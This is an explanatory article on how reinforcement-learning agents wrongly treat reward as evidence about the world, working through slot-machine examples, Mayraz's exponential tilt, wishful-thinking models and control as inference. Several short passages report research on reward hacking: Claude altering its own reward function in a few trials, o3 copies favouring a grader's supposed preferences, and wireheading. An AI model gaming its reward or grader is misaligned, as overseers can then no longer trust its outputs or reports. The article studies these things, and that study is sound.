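# When agents wrongly treat their own reward as evidence about the world

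## What reward can and cannot tell an agent about the world

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by acting and receiving a number, the reward, after each action. The agent tries to make the reward large through learning or planning. To do this well, it usually needs some model of how the world works, which it has to build from the same experience that brings the rewards. The agent can then mistakenly treat a state of affairs as more probable because it would bring a high reward, when nothing it has observed supports the change. People make a similar mistake in wishful thinking, but in software it usually has a technical cause, such as an equation that uses a reward where a probability should be, or a training set that holds only the episodes that went well.

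### An agent at a slot machine

A casino has equal numbers of two kinds of slot machine that look the same. A loose machine pays one coin on 70 percent of pulls, and a tight machine does so on 30 percent. An agent at one of these machines can take two actions, pulling the lever for a fee of 0.55 coins or leaving. The state is whatever determines the chances of what comes next. Here that is the kind of machine, which the agent cannot see. The agent's observation after a pull is either a coin in the tray or an empty tray. Its reward is the payout minus the fee.

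A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions, often a probabilistic one. "Pull until the tray has stayed empty twice in a row, then leave" is a policy. A world model (or dynamics) is the agent's set of probabilities for what happens next, given the current state and an action. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, writes these probabilities as $p(x' \mid x, u)$, where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the action and $x'$ is the next state. An agent doesn't need a world model to learn a policy, since it can learn one by trial and error alone.

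The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, that is, over one run of the task from start to finish. Later rewards often count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. The value function is the agent's estimate of the return that follows from a state. A state's value can differ from its immediate reward. Standing in front of a loose machine gives no reward, but the state has a positive value because each pull from there earns 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15 coins on average. Each pull of a tight machine loses 0.25 coins on average.

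So it matters a lot which machine this is. An agent that cannot see the state can keep a belief state, a probability for each state it might be in, and update it as observations arrive. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

### Three uses of one number

An agent's reward is one of the things it observes. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the reward signal as "one special observation of the world". *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a similar setup in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. The environment sends AIXI an observation and a reward at every step, and each action can depend on all earlier observations and rewards. The usual treatment of POMDPs, however, computes the belief state from past observations and actions only. In *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially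 Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Izadi and Precup (2005) argued that this wastes information that could help identify the hidden state. They included rewards in the update and found that this improved both speed and solution quality on several standard test problems.

There is still a case for leaving rewards out of the agent's observations. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, regard rewards as a construct for ranking behaviour by how well it solves the task, and point out that a system often has rewards during training but none in use. In one of their test problems, an agent moves back and forth along a corridor of five cells. It is rewarded for loading at one end and unloading at the other, but cannot directly observe whether it is carrying anything. If the agent could see its rewards, it could infer from a reward at the loading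 end that it had arrived empty, which would make the problem different and easier. Both sides accept that an observed reward carries information, but they disagree about which signals a designer should let the agent use.

Reward is also the goal; *Principles of Robot Autonomy* says in so many words that it "defines the goal of the agent". In this use it works as a weight in an average. Call the agent's probability that the machine is loose $b$. One pull is then worth

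$$b \times 0.15 + (1-b) \times (-0.25) = 0.40\,b - 0.25$$

coins, and an agent with time for only one pull should take it if $b$ is above 0.625. The amounts 0.15 and −0.25 are payoffs (economists would say utilities): how good each state of the world would be for the agent, whether or not it has come about. The payoffs and the probability are separate factors in the sum. Nothing in the sum lets a payoff set $b$.

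Reward also changes the learner. A training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more frequent, but the finished policy need not represent reward at all. The 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes this point about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly using the rewards it collects. If a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, the presses strengthen whatever inside the robot led it to do that, but the robot won't necessarily want the button pressed.

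It is an open empirical question how far this holds for current systems. A sequel to the essay, *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), keeps the main claims but withdraws one argument for them. Language models read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, whereas the argument depended on an agent learning about reward too late in training for reward-directed thinking to be reinforced. The sequel's best evidence is an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

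Some newer evidence, however, suggests that a training signal can become, at least in part, a goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader (the process that assigns reward) favours some feature of code, while another authority, such as the user, favours its opposite. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The two copies' behaviour differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, and the gap tended to be wider in later versions. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a model can care about its grader's approval and still leave the reward function alone. The experiment did not test whether a training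 signal also distorts what a model takes to be true. It measured how beliefs about reward affect actions, whereas the mistake at issue here is forming beliefs on the basis of reward.

### One payout, and none

Suppose the agent pulls once and a coin drops. Before the pull it gave "loose" a probability of 0.5, which is the prior. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the observed data, here 0.7 for "loose" and 0.3 for "tight". Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales so that the results add up to 1, which gives the posterior:

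$$P(\text{loose} \mid \text{payout}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.5}{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = 0.7$$

An empty tray would have lowered the probability to 0.3. Two payouts in a row would raise it to about 0.84, and a payout followed by an empty tray would return it to 0.5.

This is learning from reward as it should be, and it is easy to misread what did the work. That the coin was welcome played no part. If the machines gave electric shocks at the same two rates, one shock would raise the probability of the shock-prone kind to 0.7 in just the same way. The size of the prize is irrelevant too, as long as both kinds of machine pay the same prize. (If loose machines paid in copper and tight ones in silver, a silver coin would settle the question, but only because the two hypotheses would then disagree about what comes out.)

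Now suppose that nobody has pulled the lever, so the agent has only its prior. It raises its probability for "loose" from 0.5 to 0.7 because a loose machine would be nice. This is the same number as before, but now the agent has no evidence for it. At 0.5, a pull is worth −0.05 coins and the agent should walk away. At 0.7, it computes a gain of 0.03, so it plays a game that loses money on average. If a coin then drops, the agent moves to 0.84 when the evidence supports only 0.7, because it has in effect counted a payout that never happened.

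A single phantom payout does little harm in the long run, because real pulls will outweigh it. But if there is one phantom for every real pull, the agent becomes more certain that a tight machine is loose as it collects more data. In log odds (the logarithm of the probability of "loose" divided by that of "tight"), a payout adds 0.85 and an empty tray subtracts 0.85. A tight machine pays 30 percent of the time, so each real pull lowers the log odds by 0.34 on average, while each phantom raises them by 0.85.

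An agent makes the reward-as-evidence error when it raises or lowers the probability it assigns to a hypothesis because of the reward it would receive if the hypothesis were true, with no data to support the change. A pessimistic agent, for example, considers a hypothesis less probable because the reward would be high.

A larger prize can make an agent more willing to play without changing its beliefs about the machine. If the prize rises from one coin to ten, even a tight machine returns three coins per pull on average, for a fee of 0.55. Any sensible agent will now pull the lever, though its probability that the machine is loose is still 0.5. Stakes should affect decisions, so eagerness to play doesn't show that the agent has treated its reward as evidence about the machine. A test for that error has to examine the agent's probabilities.

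### The payoff-change test

The test is to hold the data fixed, change only what the outcomes are worth, and see whether the agent's probabilities move. Write $H$ for a hypothesis, $D$ for the data and $u$ for the payoffs. An agent free of the error satisfies

$$P(H \mid D, u) = P(H \mid D)$$

whatever $u$ is, provided that $u$ itself carries no news about $H$.

Barron (2020), in *Belief updating*, ran what amounts to this test on people. His participants faced two possible states of the world, learned the prior probability of each (anything from 1/6 to 5/6), and then saw a series of partly reliable signals, reporting their belief after each one. For some of them both states paid the same. For the others one state carried a larger bonus. Barron's model of the update is the slot-machine arithmetic with some dials added:

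$$\text{new log odds} = \delta \times \text{old log odds} \pm \gamma \times \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here $q$ is the chance that a signal is correct, the sign depends on which state the signal favours, and $\gamma$ may differ between good news and bad. Under Bayes' rule, $\delta$ and both $\gamma$s equal 1. A wishful updater has a larger $\gamma$ for good news. Barron found no such asymmetry. People came close to Bayes' rule on average, and although individuals varied a great deal, he found no sizeable group of wishful updaters. Other experiments, many about people's beliefs about themselves, have given mixed results.

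Barron's design also shows how a bonus can distort what people report without changing what they believe. He paid participants for accurate reports, which gives a cautious person who will collect a bonus if state A is true a reason to report A as less likely than they think it is. The accuracy payment then insures them against missing the bonus. Barron measured this distortion in a separate part of the experiment and corrected for it.

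Rewards often come from someone who knows something the recipient doesn't, and they can then be evidence about the world. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, showed how a bonus offered by an informed manager, teacher or parent can lower the recipient's opinion of the task or of their own ability, since an easy job shouldn't need extra pay. Bremzen, Khokhlova and colleagues (2015), in *Bad News*, tested a simplified version of this theory in the laboratory, and Suvorov (2019), in *Two experiments on the interaction of information, incentives and motivation*, describes the design. The agent, here a person, earns 30 points for working hard, which costs 15 points if the task is easy and 45 if it is hard, with equal chances. The principal, who plays the employer, knows the cost and may offer a bonus of 20. In equilibrium, the principal never offers the bonus for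 an easy task and offers it two times in three for a hard one. An agent with nothing else to go on should therefore conclude that the task is certainly hard if there is a bonus, and lower the probability of a hard task from 0.5 to 0.25 if there isn't.

*Bad News* reports that most participants correctly read a high reward as bad news about the task, even though the bonus made them work harder on the project it applied to. To separate this inference from the bonus's direct effect on effort, the experimenters gave each agent a second, equally difficult project that the bonus did not apply to. People make the same inference outside the laboratory game. Cryder, London and colleagues (2010) found in *Informative inducement* that people judged research studies to be riskier when the studies paid participants more.

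A test that only checks whether beliefs change when payoffs change would count all these people as making the error, even though they are reasoning well. Experimenters can avoid this by having the payoffs set at random, or by someone who doesn't know the relevant facts, and making sure the agent knows it. Bremzen and colleagues ran a second condition like this, in which the principal did not know how hard the task was, so the bonus carried no information about its difficulty. Barron got similar protection by telling participants the prior.

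Some other failings can be mistaken for this error. An agent that learns to get coins by kicking the machine is reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways its designers did not intend, but its beliefs about the machine may be accurate. An agent that reports a probability of 0.7 while its own is still 0.5 is lying. An agent that neglects the casino's mix of machines (a $\delta$ below 1, in Barron's terms) or adjusts its probability too little after every pull (a pair of $\gamma$s below 1) is inaccurate, but the size of its inaccuracy doesn't depend on which kind of machine would pay it best.

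Agents can acquire this error in several ways. The most direct is using a payoff in place of the likelihood in Bayes' rule, which multiplies each probability by an exponential of its payoff (an exponential tilt). A planner can compute its probabilities as if a good outcome were guaranteed. A policy can learn from a record of successful episodes, in which a bad bet that succeeded looks the same as a good one. A world model that learns partly from reward can become less accurate about anything that doesn't affect the reward.

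Reward can also be legitimate evidence about what is worth wanting. The agents in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) learn a utility function from reward, and the danger is that an agent may influence the evidence it learns from. *Embedded Agency* has a cartoon of the extreme case, in which the part of an agent that pursues goals finds it useful to fool the part that forms beliefs. Hope, fear and self-regard can likewise distort people's beliefs. Language models learn first from human writing and then, in many cases, from reward for answers that a grader likes, and a grader may like an answer for reasons other than its being true.

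## When the payoff of a hypothesis counts as evidence for it

An agent that raises its probability for "loose" from 0.5 to 0.7 without pulling the lever has done something that looks very much like a Bayesian update. The economist Guy Mayraz turned this resemblance into a model of wishful thinking in people. Mayraz (2011), in *Priors and Desires*, put the payoff of a state where Bayes' rule has the likelihood. If $f(s)$ is the payoff in state $s$, the person's belief is

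$$\pi(s) \propto p(s)\, e^{\psi f(s)}$$

where $\propto$ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1". This is the exponential tilt.

Here $p$ stands for the beliefs of a disinterested observer, someone with the same information who would be equally well off in every state. $\psi$ measures optimism. A positive $\psi$ raises the probability the person gives to high-payoff states, while a pessimist has a negative $\psi$, which lowers it. A realist has $\psi = 0$ and believes $p$ whatever the payoffs are, so only a realist passes the payoff-change test.

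Bayes' rule has the same form, with the likelihood of the data in place of $e^{\psi f(s)}$, so $\psi f(s)$ acts as a log likelihood. Mayraz's optimist is like a Bayesian who thinks that nature chose the state of the world to favor her, in which case a high payoff in a state would be evidence for that state.

### What the tilt does to a belief

For a good state $G$ and a bad state $B$, the formula is simplest in log odds:

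$$\log\frac{\pi(G)}{\pi(B)} = \log\frac{p(G)}{p(B)} + \psi\,[f(G) - f(B)]$$

Suppose a disinterested observer would give the good state a probability of 0.2, and an agent has $\psi = 1$. If the good state pays 1 more than the bad one, the agent multiplies the odds of the good state by $e$, about 2.72, which raises its probability to 0.40. If it pays 3 more, the factor is about 20 and the probability becomes 0.83. A pessimist with $\psi = -1$ lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.08 when the good state pays 1 more. In the casino, a pull of a loose machine is worth 0.40 coins more than a pull of a tight one, so an agent that raises its probability of a loose machine from 0.5 to 0.7 has a $\psi$ of about 2.1 per coin.

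Because $\psi$ is measured per coin, the strength of the tilt depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which policy is best, so designers often feel free to rescale rewards. But if $\psi$ stays fixed, this makes the tilt ten times as strong in log odds. Adding ten to every payoff doesn't change the beliefs.

The tilt shifts a belief more when the evidence leaves more uncertainty. Mayraz shows that if a quantity has a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, and each unit of it is worth $a$, the tilt shifts the mean by $\psi a \sigma^2$ and does not change the variance. For someone who gains from a high price, with $\psi a = 0.1$, the expected price rises by 10 if the price has a standard deviation of 10, but by only 0.4 if better information has reduced the standard deviation to 2.

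The tilt can also make an agent treat unrelated facts as connected. In another of Mayraz's examples, a manager is working on a merger. Whether it succeeds and whether it matters for promotion are independent, and each has a 1/2 chance. The payoff is 1 if the deal matters and succeeds, −1 if it matters and fails, and 0 if it doesn't matter. With $\psi = \log 2$, the manager gives success a probability of 2/3. On learning that the deal matters, the manager raises this to 4/5, although the news has no bearing on the deal's chances. If the manager instead learns that the deal failed, the manager's probability that it mattered drops from 5/9 to 1/3. Both updates follow Bayes' rule given the tilted starting point, though someone who saw only the updates might conclude that the manager can't apply it.

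### Why the weight is an exponential

Many other formulas would make pleasant states more probable. Mayraz proved that only the exponential formula satisfies a set of four assumptions, as long as at least three states have positive probability. He offers the assumptions as simplifications and doesn't claim that a sensible person ought to satisfy them.

- Absolute continuity: payoffs never make an impossible state possible, or a possible state impossible. This excludes a person who expects to win a lottery without holding a ticket.
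- Consequentialism: the relative probability of two states depends only on the payoffs in those two states. This excludes a person who overrates the single best outcome and nothing else, because an outcome would then lose its advantage over a third one as soon as something better came along.
- Shift-invariance: adding the same amount to the payoff in every state leaves beliefs alone. This excludes a person who becomes more optimistic just from being richer whatever happens.
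- Prize-continuity: a tiny change in payoffs has only a tiny effect on beliefs. This excludes a jump from neutrality to conviction over a penny.

The proof starts from $p$, the beliefs when all payoffs are equal. By absolute continuity, a state with zero probability under $p$ has zero probability whatever the payoffs, so any tilted belief equals $p(s)$ times a weight that might depend on the state and on the whole list of payoffs. By consequentialism, changing the payoff in one state can't alter the ratio of two other states' probabilities, so the weight of a state can depend only on that state and its own payoff. By shift-invariance, the beliefs are $p$ whenever every state has the same payoff, so all states must share one weight function, $\nu$.

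Now give one state a payoff of $x$ and another a payoff of 0, then add $y$ to both. Shift-invariance keeps their relative probability fixed:

$$\frac{\nu(x+y)}{\nu(y)} = \frac{\nu(x)}{\nu(0)}$$

If $\sigma(x)$ is the logarithm of $\nu(x)/\nu(0)$, the equation becomes $\sigma(x+y) = \sigma(x) + \sigma(y)$. Multiplying the payoff by a fraction therefore multiplies $\sigma$ by the same fraction, so $\sigma(x) = \psi x$ for every fraction $x$, with $\psi = \sigma(1)$. Prize-continuity extends this to irrational $x$, and undoing the logarithm gives $\nu(x)/\nu(0) = e^{\psi x}$.

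With only two states, consequentialism imposes no restriction and the theorem fails. Mayraz gives a counterexample in which state $A$ has the weight $1 + (f(A) - f(B))^2$ and state $B$ has the weight 1. The exponential shape comes from assuming shift-invariance. Kovach's *Twisting the truth* (2020) generalises the optimistic half of Mayraz's model without that assumption. In one version of his model, the weight can be any increasing function of the payoff, including one that stays constant across moderate payoffs and distorts beliefs only when something very good or very bad could happen.

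The theorem concerns which distortions are simple enough to model. Regardless of the theorem, any program that adds a multiple of the reward to a log probability and then renormalises is applying the exponential tilt.

### Applying the tilt more than once

In Mayraz's model, new data change $p$ by Bayes' rule and the payoffs tilt the result once, so the tilt doesn't build up over time. Since both steps are multiplications, their order makes no difference. The optimist has a fixed head start, which enough evidence will overcome. At a tight machine, overcoming a head start of 1 in log odds takes about three extra pulls.

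A program can lose this protection if it mistakenly uses the tilted belief as the prior for the next step and tilts it again. After $n$ steps without any data, the log odds have grown by $n\psi$ times the payoff gap. With $\psi = 1$ and a gap of 1, a probability of 0.2 becomes 0.40, then 0.65, 0.83, 0.93 and 0.97. After ten steps it is 0.9998.

At a gap of 1, the belief stays at 0.2 only if every step brings an observation 2.72 times as probable in the bad state as in the good one, and at a gap of 3, 20 times as probable. Undoing ten steps at a gap of 1 takes evidence of about 22,000 to 1 in favor of the bad state. In the casino, a tilt after every pull has the same effect as the phantom payouts: the agent becomes certain that a tight machine is loose if $\psi$ times the gap exceeds 0.34, the average contrary evidence from a pull. At a gap of 0.40 coins, this happens for any $\psi$ above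 0.85. Below that, the agent still reaches the truth, but more slowly.

People may do something similar when they interpret news. *Wishful Thinking* (Caplin and Leahy, 2019) describes a person who distorts each new signal towards the state she would like, then applies Bayes' rule correctly to the distorted signal. If the payoffs stay the same, her beliefs can drift further and further from reality. The distortion vanishes as her prior approaches 0 or 1, because she then has little left to gain. Caplin and Leahy suggest that people might distort the news from day to day but occasionally review and recalibrate their beliefs.

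A spiral can also start if beliefs affect the stakes, even when the tilt is always applied to the undistorted $p$. Mayraz's example is an investor with logarithmic utility and an asset that either doubles the money put into it or loses it all. If she gives the good outcome a probability $q$ above one half, her best choice is to invest a fraction $2q - 1$ of her wealth. Say the true probability is 0.6. She starts without a stake, so she believes the true probability and invests 20 percent. The investment gives her a stake in the good outcome, so with $\psi = 1$ her belief rises to 0.69, and she increases her investment to 38 percent.

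Mayraz stops after one revision, but a second would take the investor to a belief of 0.77 and an investment of 54 percent. Her original choice would have raised the expected logarithm of her wealth by 0.020. Her choice after one revision raises it by 0.001, and her choice after two lowers it by 0.053, so she would have done better to leave all her money in cash. At $\psi = 1$, her belief keeps rising towards certainty with further revisions. At $\psi = 0.5$, it settles at 0.69, where the investment it leads her to make no longer changes it. Mayraz (2008), in the first version of *Priors and Desires*, treated choice as an equilibrium of this kind. Kovach found the same threshold of 1 in a market with two traders, above which they would keep trading towards more extreme holdings. He thought this implausible for people, and suggested that their beliefs adjust slowly or that something else holds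 them back.

### The same formula as a best compromise

Caplin and Leahy reached the exponential tilt from a different direction. They assumed that people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, so that a rosy belief is worth having, but that a belief becomes harder to maintain as it moves away from the evidence. They measured the distance of a belief $q$ from $p$ by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

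$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_s q(s) \log\frac{q(s)}{p(s)}$$

This is zero when the two agree, and infinite if $q$ gives any probability to a state that $p$ rules out. The person chooses $q$ to maximise the payoff she expects minus the cost of distortion, which (writing $\psi$ for their $\theta$) is

$$\sum_s q(s) f(s) - \frac{1}{\psi} D(q \,\|\, p)$$

A large $\psi$ means that distortion is cheap. To find the best $q$, let $Z = \sum_s p(s) e^{\psi f(s)}$, the number that rescales the tilted belief $\pi$ so that it adds up to 1. By the definition of $\pi$, the payoff $f(s)$ equals $\frac{1}{\psi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(s)}{p(s)} + \log Z\right]$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

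$$\frac{1}{\psi}\log Z - \frac{1}{\psi} D(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

Only the second term depends on $q$, and it is smallest when $q = \pi$. The best compromise is therefore Mayraz's formula.

The first term, $\frac{1}{\psi}\log Z$, is what a gamble is worth to such a person, and it is always at least the honest average. If she has a 0.2 chance of winning one coin and $\psi = 1$, her belief rises to 0.40, so she expects 0.40 coins. Subtracting the penalty of 0.11 for distorting her belief leaves 0.29, compared with the honest average of 0.20. For small $\psi$, the value is roughly the mean payoff plus $\psi/2$ times its variance, so she likes risk for its own sake.

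Because the weighting is exponential in the payoff, it can greatly distort beliefs about long shots. A 0.02 chance of ten coins has the same average payoff of 0.20, but with $\psi = 1$ she becomes 99.8 percent sure of winning and values the ticket at about 6.1 coins. Caplin and Leahy's claim that low-probability events remain low-probability for a wishful thinker holds only while the payoffs are modest compared with $1/\psi$.

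They use the model to explain procrastination. Doing a task today lowers a person's utility by 1. Doing it tomorrow lowers it by 0.5 if she turns out to be free and by 2 if she is busy, with equal chances. Waiting therefore lowers her utility by 1.25 on average, so she should do the task today. With $\psi = 1$ she gives herself an 82 percent chance of being free, expects waiting to lower her utility by only 0.77, and puts the task off. Including the penalty for distorting her beliefs, the total loss from waiting is 0.99, just below the loss of 1 from doing the task today. An observer who saw only her choices couldn't tell whether she had distorted beliefs or unusual tastes.

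An agent with a negative $\psi$ is cautious. Caplin and Leahy adapted their mathematics from Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's robust control theory, in which a decision maker who distrusts her model plans with probabilities tilted towards bad outcomes. Such caution can be deliberate, and it does not distort her beliefs if she uses the tilted probabilities only for planning.

The exponential depends on the choice of distance. *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (Burgh and Melo, 2024) shows this by working through a family of alternatives. One of them, the modified chi-squared distance, adds up the squared differences $(q(s) - p(s))^2$, each divided by $p(s)$. If the distance has a weight of 1, a prior of 0.2 and a payoff gap of 1 lead to a belief of 0.28, compared with 0.40 under the Kullback-Leibler distance. If the weight is small enough, the person gives the worst states zero probability.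 Other distances let her believe in the best state even though the prior rules it out. Both results violate absolute continuity, and the first is especially dangerous for a learner because Bayes' rule can never revive a hypothesis with zero probability.

Mayraz's model uses the same formula as Caplin and Leahy's, but its optimist has no general taste for risk. Her beliefs depend on what she already has at stake, so she judges a new gamble on an unrelated event by the undistorted $p$. Caplin and Leahy's person forms a separate belief for each option she considers, so every uncertain option looks better to her than it is.

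### Whether costly mistakes keep beliefs honest

Whether higher stakes reduce wishful thinking depends on which stakes rise. They can be the difference in payoff between the good state and the bad one, or how much a person loses by acting on a wrong belief.

*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) presents a model in which the second kind of stake limits how biased beliefs become. People in the model hold the beliefs that maximise their average wellbeing over time, counting both the pleasure of anticipation and the results of their decisions. A little optimism always increases wellbeing, because the pleasure from a small bias $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to it, say as $a\varepsilon$, while the harm grows only with its square, say as $\frac{1}{2}k\varepsilon^2$. The harm grows this slowly because a small departure from the best decision barely worsens the result. The best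 bias is then $a/k$, so if mistakes become five times as harmful, the bias shrinks to a fifth.

Mayraz's formula has no $k$. The harm from errors can reduce the bias only indirectly, by giving people a reason to collect information that narrows $p$. If no good information is available, a severe penalty can make matters worse, as in his example of an optimistic criminal. Suppose the true chance of being caught is 0.5 and $\psi = 1$. With a punishment of 1, the criminal estimates the chance of being caught at 0.27 and expects to lose 0.27. Doubling the punishment lowers that estimate to 0.12 and the expected loss to 0.24, and tripling it lowers the expected loss to 0.14. If going straight would mean losing 0.25, the mild punishment deters the criminal but the two harsher ones don't. Better policing always helps, because it raises the true probability of being caught.

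In Caplin and Leahy's model, people also hold beliefs for the pleasure they bring, but the implausibility of a belief restrains them. The model leaves out the harm from bad decisions, so that harm doesn't reduce their bias, which grows with the payoff gap as in Mayraz's model. In Kovach's model, what people already own distorts their beliefs, which they don't choose.

An experimenter could compare these theories by paying people for accurate predictions and varying the payment. In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) showed that Brunnermeier and Parker's model predicts a bias inversely proportional to the accuracy bonus, while his own predicts that the bias stays the same. Varying how uncertain people are, or how much they gain if the good state is true, can't distinguish the two models, because both predict a larger bias when either increases. Mayraz raised the bonus fivefold and found no decrease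 in bias. In *Testing Models of Belief Bias*, Coutts (2015) found that the bias grew with the payments for accuracy, but in the published version, *Testing models of belief bias* (2019), he concluded that such theories fail overall to explain how beliefs respond to financial incentives.

Kovach points to another difference between the models that an experiment could use. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, people's beliefs depend on their available options, so adding an option can change what they believe and therefore how they choose among the old ones. In Kovach's model and Mayraz's, the available options don't affect beliefs as long as people's existing stakes stay the same. To distinguish Mayraz's model from Caplin and Leahy's, an experimenter could offer a gamble to people who have no stake in its outcome and ask for their probabilities before they accept. Under Mayraz's model, they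 should give the same probabilities as a disinterested observer, whereas under Caplin and Leahy's they should already be too optimistic about the gamble they are considering.

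## Planning by assuming success

A planning program can end up with the same distorted beliefs as the optimistic people in Mayraz's and Caplin and Leahy's models, because of how its designer posed the problem. The designer asks which actions the agent probably took, given that everything went well, instead of which action has the best prospects. The answer includes good luck as well as sensible actions, and the program may then plan as though it will be lucky.

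This approach is called control as inference, or planning as inference. It appeals to designers because they can reuse decades of work on software that infers causes from effects, such as diseases from symptoms. In 1988, Gregory Cooper recast decision problems drawn as networks of variables as inference problems. Emanuel Todorov showed in 2006 that inference can solve a class of optimal control problems, and in the same year Marc Toussaint and Amos Storkey applied it to sequences of actions with uncertain results. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) brought the many versions into one framework, which later papers usually take as their reference point.

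### Adding a success variable

Levine gives every time step $t$ an extra yes/no variable, $O_t$, which stands for success at that step. Its probability is the exponential of the reward:

$$P(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = e^{r(s_t, a_t)}$$

Here $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ is the action. A probability can't exceed 1, so this only works if no reward is above zero. Subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward meets this condition and leaves the final answers unchanged.

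The planner then treats every $O_t$ as if someone had observed it to be 1, and applies Bayes' rule to whole trajectories. A trajectory $\tau$ is a sequence of states and actions. If all actions are equally likely beforehand,

$$P(\tau \mid \text{success}) \propto \Big[P(s_1)\prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\Big]\, \exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

The bracketed term is the probability that the world would produce these states in response to these actions. The other factor gives more weight to trajectories with a high return. The exponential is convenient because it turns the sum of rewards over an episode into a product, and the probabilities of separate successes also combine by multiplication.

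In a world without chance, this is a sound way to plan. Each action has only one possible result, so the bracket is the same for every possible trajectory, and the most probable trajectory is the one with the highest return. When outcomes depend on chance, a trajectory can have a high return because the agent chose well or because it got lucky, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

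### A gamble against a safe bet

Suppose an agent has to choose once between two actions. The gamble pays 4 with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 0.4 on average. The safe action always pays 1. The agent has no prior leaning towards either. Subtracting 4 from each reward gives 0 for a win, −4 for a loss and −3 for the safe action, and Bayes' rule does the rest:

| What happens | Probability beforehand | Probability of success | Product | Probability given success |
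|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, win | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0500 | 0.60 |
| Gamble, lose | 0.45 | 0.018 | 0.0082 | 0.10 |
| Safe action | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.0249 | 0.30 |

The planner picks the gamble with probability 0.70, although the safe action is worth two and a half times as much. It also calculates that, if it gambles, it will win with probability 0.86 (0.0500 out of 0.0582), when the true chance is 0.1.

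The 86 percent figure is arithmetically correct. If someone ran this choice many times and kept only the runs marked as successes, 86 percent of the gambles among them would be wins. The mistake is to use the figure as a forecast, because the agent hasn't acted yet and is assuming a success that nobody has observed. The payoff-change test exposes the mistake. With a prize of 2 instead of 4, the planner would put the chance of winning at 45 percent, and with a prize of 6 at 98 percent, though the gamble's odds are the same in each case.

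Conditioning on success distorts an agent's beliefs about hidden facts as well as about future luck. In the casino, an agent that plans a single pull this way raises its probability that the machine is loose from 0.5 to 0.59 before touching the lever. It values the pull at 0.07 coins instead of −0.05, so it prefers playing to leaving.

Replacing the exponential with a probability of success simply proportional to the reward would improve the planner's choices but make its forecast worse. Suppose a win counts as 1, the safe action as 0.25 and a loss as 0. The planner would then pick the gamble with a probability of only 0.29, and the odds between the two actions would match the ratio of their average rewards. But a losing gamble could never count as a success, so a planner that assumed success would be certain that the gamble wins.

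### Where the optimism enters the calculation

For longer tasks, the planner works backwards from the last step instead of listing every trajectory. It computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. This calculation is called a backup, or Bellman backup, after the mathematician Richard Bellman.

Let $V(s)$ be the logarithm of the probability that everything from state $s$ onwards succeeds, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the same quantity once the agent has taken action $a$. Success from here on requires success now, with probability $e^{r(s,a)}$, and success from whichever state $s'$ comes next, with probability $e^{V(s')}$. The planner doesn't know what comes next, so it averages the second factor over the possibilities. Multiplying the two and taking the logarithm gives

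$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log E\big[e^{V(s')}\big]$$

An ordinary planner would use

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')]$$

The two are equal if only one next state is possible. If the possible next states differ in value, the first is larger, because taking exponentials before averaging gives extra weight to the best of them. Levine points out that a single very good outcome can dominate the result even if the likely outcomes are terrible. In the example, the logarithm of the average exponential is 1.85 for the gamble and 1 for the safe action. An ordinary planner would gamble only if the chance of winning were at least 25 percent, while this one prefers the gamble at any chance above 3.2 percent.

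The same calculation changes the world model. Given success, the probability of moving to $s'$ becomes

$$P(s' \mid s, a, \text{success}) = \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{V(s')}}{E\big[e^{V}\big]}$$

which is the exponential tilt, with the value of the next state as its payoff. Levine's interpretation is that the planner assumes it can steer the world's chances as well as its own actions, at a price that grows as the chances move away from the true ones. In the gamble, it shifts the probability of winning from 0.1 to 0.86 and so expects 3.43. The price of the shift, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 1.58, which leaves the 1.85. Caplin and Leahy's wishful thinker strikes the same bargain, but at least she gets some enjoyment out of her rosy forecast. A robot that assumes its wheels won't slip gets nothing for it.

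### Holding the dynamics fixed

The remedy in Levine's review is to let reward change the policy and nothing else. It uses variational inference, a standard technique for replacing an awkward probability distribution by a simpler one, $q$. The technique minimises a quantity called the variational free energy, which measures (up to a constant) how far $q$ is from the distribution it replaces. In the structured version, the designer decides in advance which parts of $q$ may vary. Here the probabilities of the next state must equal the true ones, and only the policy $q(a \mid s)$ is free. The best policy then maximises

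$$E\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - \log q(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

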